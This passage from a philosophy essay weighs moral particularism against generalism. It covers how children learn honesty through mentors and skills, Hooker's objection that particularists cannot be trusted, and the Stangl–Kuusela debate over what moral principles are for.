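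Sandis's distinction between traits and acts suggests that Joan could teach her daughter to be honest, rather than never to lie. The girl then won't have to unlearn the lesson when she discovers that she may keep a friend's secret. But "be honest" means nothing to a small child until someone has explained, for example, that it's dishonest to blame her brother for a vase she broke, so her first lessons will still be about acts.

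### Mentors and skills

Kraft takes a fuller account of moral education from Aristotle. He thinks Dancy explains well how reasons work, but not how people learn to recognise them. According to Dancy, the features that matter in a situation stand out to anyone who is alert, and together they give the situation a "shape". Seeing the shape is like being able to describe a building. A good description starts with what is important and shows how the rest fits around it, rather than listing everything from left to right.

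Kraft worries that people may see different shapes in the same situation. In *Hamlet*, Polonius agrees with the prince that a cloud looks like a camel, then a weasel, then a whale. This doesn't matter with clouds, but a moral view that let people see whatever shape they liked would permit anything. Agreement from others isn't enough either. Polonius may be flattering the prince, and Kraft notes that slavery once had wide popular support.

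Kraft proposes training people's perception through a continual process in which they learn social norms through laws, reject some of those norms with a mentor's guidance, consider cases, observe and question people they admire, and reflect on themselves. Joan's daughter, for example, might first learn not to lie. Joan then explains why the surprise party is different, and they discuss story characters who lied or told the truth. Later the girl asks why Joan told a neighbour she was busy when she wasn't, and begins to think about her own excuses.

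The mentor can't simply pass on her own answers, because on Aristotle's view the right amount of boldness depends partly on the person. Running into a burning building to save a child, in Kraft's example, may be courageous for most people but foolhardy for someone with asthma. The learner therefore has to understand why her mentor acts as she does, so that she can work out what the same concerns require in her own case.

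This process is a reasonable answer to the dilemma about teaching. The learner starts with something close to a simple habit, and her mentor corrects it whenever it leads her astray. Through these corrections she hears about compassion and justice when they affect honesty. Kraft starts with laws, so he also accepts much of what Hooker says about children, but he expects them to become able to judge the rules they began with.

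The weak point of this kind of teaching is that it depends on the mentor. A slaveholder's daughter could learn the local laws, discuss cases with a patient and affectionate father, and reflect carefully on her own conduct without ever seeing what was wrong with slavery. A generalist may say that she needed a principle for criticising her father, such as that nobody may own another person. A particularist can answer that she needed to listen to the people her father had enslaved. Either might have helped her, but she would not have learned to do either from her father.

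Julia Annas develops another Aristotelian idea in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), that virtue is like a practical skill such as playing the piano. She distinguishes a skill from a routine. A commuter who drives the same way to work every day without thinking may go wrong when the road is closed. An expert pianist also plays without deliberating over every note, but she still responds to the music and keeps trying to improve. A beginner copies her teacher at first, but she aims to understand what the teacher is doing and eventually to play well in her own way.

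If honesty is like this, Joan can train her daughter by repetition without producing the kind of habit the dilemma warns about, because Joan gives reasons and the girl wants to understand them. Annas thinks that people with a skill can explain to a learner what they do, so her account relies less than McDowell's on a perception that nobody can put into words.

The comparison also makes it less surprising that the virtues have to develop together. Annas observes that a pianist learns fingering and tempo together, rather than as separate skills to be combined later. Similarly, anyone who teaches a child to give without humiliating people is teaching her kindness and respect as well as generosity.

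Moral learners get worse feedback than musicians do. A pianist can usually hear that she has played a wrong note, but a man who gives thoughtless presents may receive polite thanks for them all his life. Anyone who learns virtue as a skill therefore needs friends or mentors who are honest enough to tell her when she has got something wrong.

### Generalisations that allow exceptions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little are particularists who think that moral generalisations can explain things despite having exceptions. Biologists say that fish eggs develop into fish, although most never do, because something eats them or the water is too cold. The statement is still informative because it describes what happens in conditions that show what sort of thing a fish egg is. Lance and Little call such conditions "privileged".

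They treat moral generalisations in the same way. In privileged conditions, the fact that an act is a lie counts against it. This fact doesn't count against a bluff in a game, but we understand the game as a special case that depends on the players having agreed to deceive one another. A person who understands this knows what lying is normally like, notices how the game differs, and sees why the difference matters.

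Joan can therefore tell her daughter that lying is bad because people rely on what we tell them, and the girl can then see for herself why the card game is different. Later, she may see that a persecutor who relies on the truth will use it to hurt somebody. The explanation that taught her to value honesty also helps her recognise when honesty no longer counts in an act's favour.

Learning to use such generalisations still takes practice. In a passage that Kraft quotes, Little says "it is a skill to read the world", and that this includes knowing when a pattern is reliable and when past experience is no longer a guide. Kraft compares this skill to an architect's knowledge of buildings. Most people would mention the columns on a cathedral, while an architect would also notice the flying buttresses. Others could come to see these too if she pointed them out.

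A generalist may say that these generalisations are really hedged principles like Väyrynen's. The two are similar, and the difference hardly affects Joan, who couldn't give her daughter a complete list of exceptions in either case.

### Whether people without principles can be trusted

Hooker also objects to particularism in adults. He says one purpose of morality is to assure people that others won't attack them, steal from them, lie to them or break promises to them. The law provides some of this assurance, but there are things we don't want courts to enforce, such as promises between husband and wife. People therefore need to be able to rely on one another's moral commitments.

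Hooker imagines a farmer called Patty, who wants your help bringing in her crop this week and promises to help with yours next month. Without each other's help, you would both go bankrupt. You can't sue her, she doesn't need to worry about her reputation, and all you know about her is that she is a particularist who lives by her beliefs. He says you would have little reason to trust her. Next month she might give her promise no weight, because she thinks any fact could affect whether it matters.

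Gerry makes the same offer, and he is a generalist like Ross. He believes that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promiser was coerced or deceived, or promised to do something immoral. He would break his promise to you to save the life of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. You can't say exactly how great the danger to his friend would have to be, but a one-in-a-million risk would be too small and a one-in-two risk would be enough. Hooker concludes that you should still make the deal with Gerry, because only a limited number of things could stop him from keeping his word.

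Hooker claims that if Ross's view and particularism are otherwise equally plausible, the greater trust that Ross's view would create between strangers counts heavily in its favour. He isn't assuming that Patty would act wrongly. Someone who thought it was always wrong to break a promise would be even more reliable than Gerry, but Hooker thinks that person would sometimes act wrongly by keeping one.

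Particularists might reply that you have to rely on Gerry's judgement too, since he decides when something else is more important than his promise. Hooker accepts this but says that you have far less to worry about with Gerry. He also considers the reply that a moral view could be true even if it would be bad for everyone to believe it. He agrees that this might happen if a demon threatened to punish people for believing the truth. But he thinks that in ordinary conditions, a moral view is less plausible if its wide acceptance would make people much worse off. Someone who denies that morality is meant to prevent such harm won't find this persuasive.

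A better reply to Hooker is that he tells us much more about Gerry, the generalist, than about Patty, the particularist. We know which duties Gerry recognises and roughly how he ranks them, but all we know about Patty is her theory of reasons. Ross's view alone doesn't determine how much a promise weighs. Another generalist might think that every promise counts for something but that almost any inconvenience outweighs it, and you would be foolish to rely on him. Patty might say, consistently with particularism, that she has never broken a promise to a neighbour except in an emergency.

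Hooker would point out that Patty can't rule out that some other kind of fact will change her mind. That is true, and it could matter between strangers who have nothing else to go on. But if she treats promises as default reasons, she will need to find something specific that stops this one from counting. She will also know that you helped her because she promised, and that you will go bankrupt if she doesn't help you. A particularist who ignored these facts would judge the case badly by her own standards.

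Hooker admits that some of his best friends think of themselves as particularists and are as dependable as anyone could wish. He suggests that they may live by principles like Ross's without realising it. This may be true, but it makes his objection hard to test, since any reliable particularist would count as an unwitting generalist. Dancy's simpler answer is that people can judge case by case, without a set of principles, and still be predictable to others. We can often predict what our friends will do because we know what they care about.

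A virtue ethicist has a further reason to think that Hooker is wrong about what makes people trustworthy. You would most like to know whether Patty and Gerry are honest, and you can't learn that from whether they accept particularism or Ross's view. But thick particularism does make honesty a little less predictable. If an honest person is moved by honesty only when it counts in favour of an act, you need to know what else she thinks affects whether it does. This is seldom a problem among friends, but strangers can find a publicly shared rule about promises useful even if they don't need it to decide what is right.

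### What principles are for

Dancy himself allows principles a role. In a 1993 book, he called a moral principle a reminder of the sort of importance a feature can have in suitable circumstances. Someone making a decision can use principles as a checklist so that she doesn't overlook anything. He also thought that people can learn a principle from a single case and use imaginary cases to help them see what matters in real ones.

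Stangl criticised this account in "Particularism and the Point of Moral Principles" (2006). As Kuusela explains, she argues that almost anything can matter in suitable circumstances. Folding one's hands three times in an hour could be brave if it were a forbidden signal. If every feature that can matter has a principle, there will be one about folding hands as well as one about bravery, and the checklist will be too long to help anybody. But if only some features have principles, Dancy needs to say which, and "the ones that can be morally relevant" doesn't narrow them down.

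Her other main objection concerns justification. Suppose Joan tells her colleague about the error in the report and explains that honesty is important. If she means only that honesty can be important, her explanation does little to justify what she did in this case. Principles that claim so little would also be nearly impossible to refute. A single case in which honesty matters would prove the principle about honesty, however many cases there were in which it didn't matter.

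Stangl considers whether default reasons would help. Little had suggested that experienced people notice reliable patterns, for example that stabbing someone is nearly always cruel, and presume that the next case will be similar. Stangl objects that people sometimes learn a general lesson from a single example. A man who thinks that bullying toughens children up may change his mind completely after seeing what it does to one child. She thinks Dancy can't explain this, because he holds that we can't infer how a feature counts in one case from how it counts in another.

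Kuusela answers by separating forming a principle from finding out whether it is true. Anyone can form a principle by picking out one feature of a case and leaving out the rest. An act could even be wrong in some case because it was done on a Tuesday, and we could then form the principle "acts done on a Tuesday are wrong". But this principle is false, because most of the judgements that fit it are false. Kuusela counts "lying is wrong" as true, despite its exceptions, because being a lie generally makes an act wrong. So there are not too many true principles, and particular cases can count against false ones.

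Kuusela thinks we look at different cases to understand why an act of a certain kind is wrong when it is, not to test a principle by counting cases. Lying, for example, misleads people about their options and so interferes with their ability to pursue their own goals. We don't have to respect immoral goals, which is why it may be right to lie to a persecutor. Similarly, he thinks one clear example of bullying can teach a general lesson by showing what bullying is.

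This is a good answer to Stangl's objection about single cases, but it works better for some features than for others. Seeing one child's humiliation can teach us about bullying in general because an act that didn't frighten or humiliate anyone would hardly count as bullying. Seeing the damage done by one lie teaches us less about lying, since many lies do no damage. A single case is therefore most instructive when the feature is thick, as cruelty is. McNaughton and Rawling say that thick features always count the same way, so a generalist can explain the lesson at least as easily as Kuusela can.

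Stangl demands that a principle show what actually matters in a case, which Kuusela finds morally suspect. If a doctor gives me the wrong advice about my grandmother's medicine and she dies, the doctor may be to blame and not me. But if I follow someone's moral advice and do something terrible, I am still responsible. He thinks I am also responsible when I follow a principle, and that people who expect a principle to decide for them are trying to escape this responsibility. The philosopher Lars Hertzberg calls this tendency "moral escapism".

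Kuusela is right that we are responsible for how we use principles, but this doesn't show that Stangl asks too much of them. A ship's captain is responsible for her ship however accurate her charts are, and she still has good reason to want accurate ones. Stangl could agree with Kuusela about responsibility and still want principles to do more than identify what might matter.

His account of how principles help people to judge is more convincing. He compares a principle to a measuring rod, which lets us compare two tables without putting them side by side. A person who judges one case by comparing it directly with another has to ignore many irrelevant details that can easily confuse her, and a principle leaves these out. It can also help with situations unlike any she has experienced, which may be one reason principles are useful in teaching. Joan's daughter may have been taught about blackmail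 long before anyone tries it on her, and she will then know to take a threat to reveal a secret seriously.

Dancy calls principles crutches, which suggests that a learner should eventually be able to do without them. Kuusela thinks they can have a lasting effect. Once a person has made a principle her own, it can direct her attention and become part of her moral outlook, even if she seldom thinks about it. Stories can shape her outlook too, so a particularist can accept this without saying that moral judgement depends on principles. If Kuusela is right, a rule that Joan's daughter learned at six may still affect what she notices at forty.
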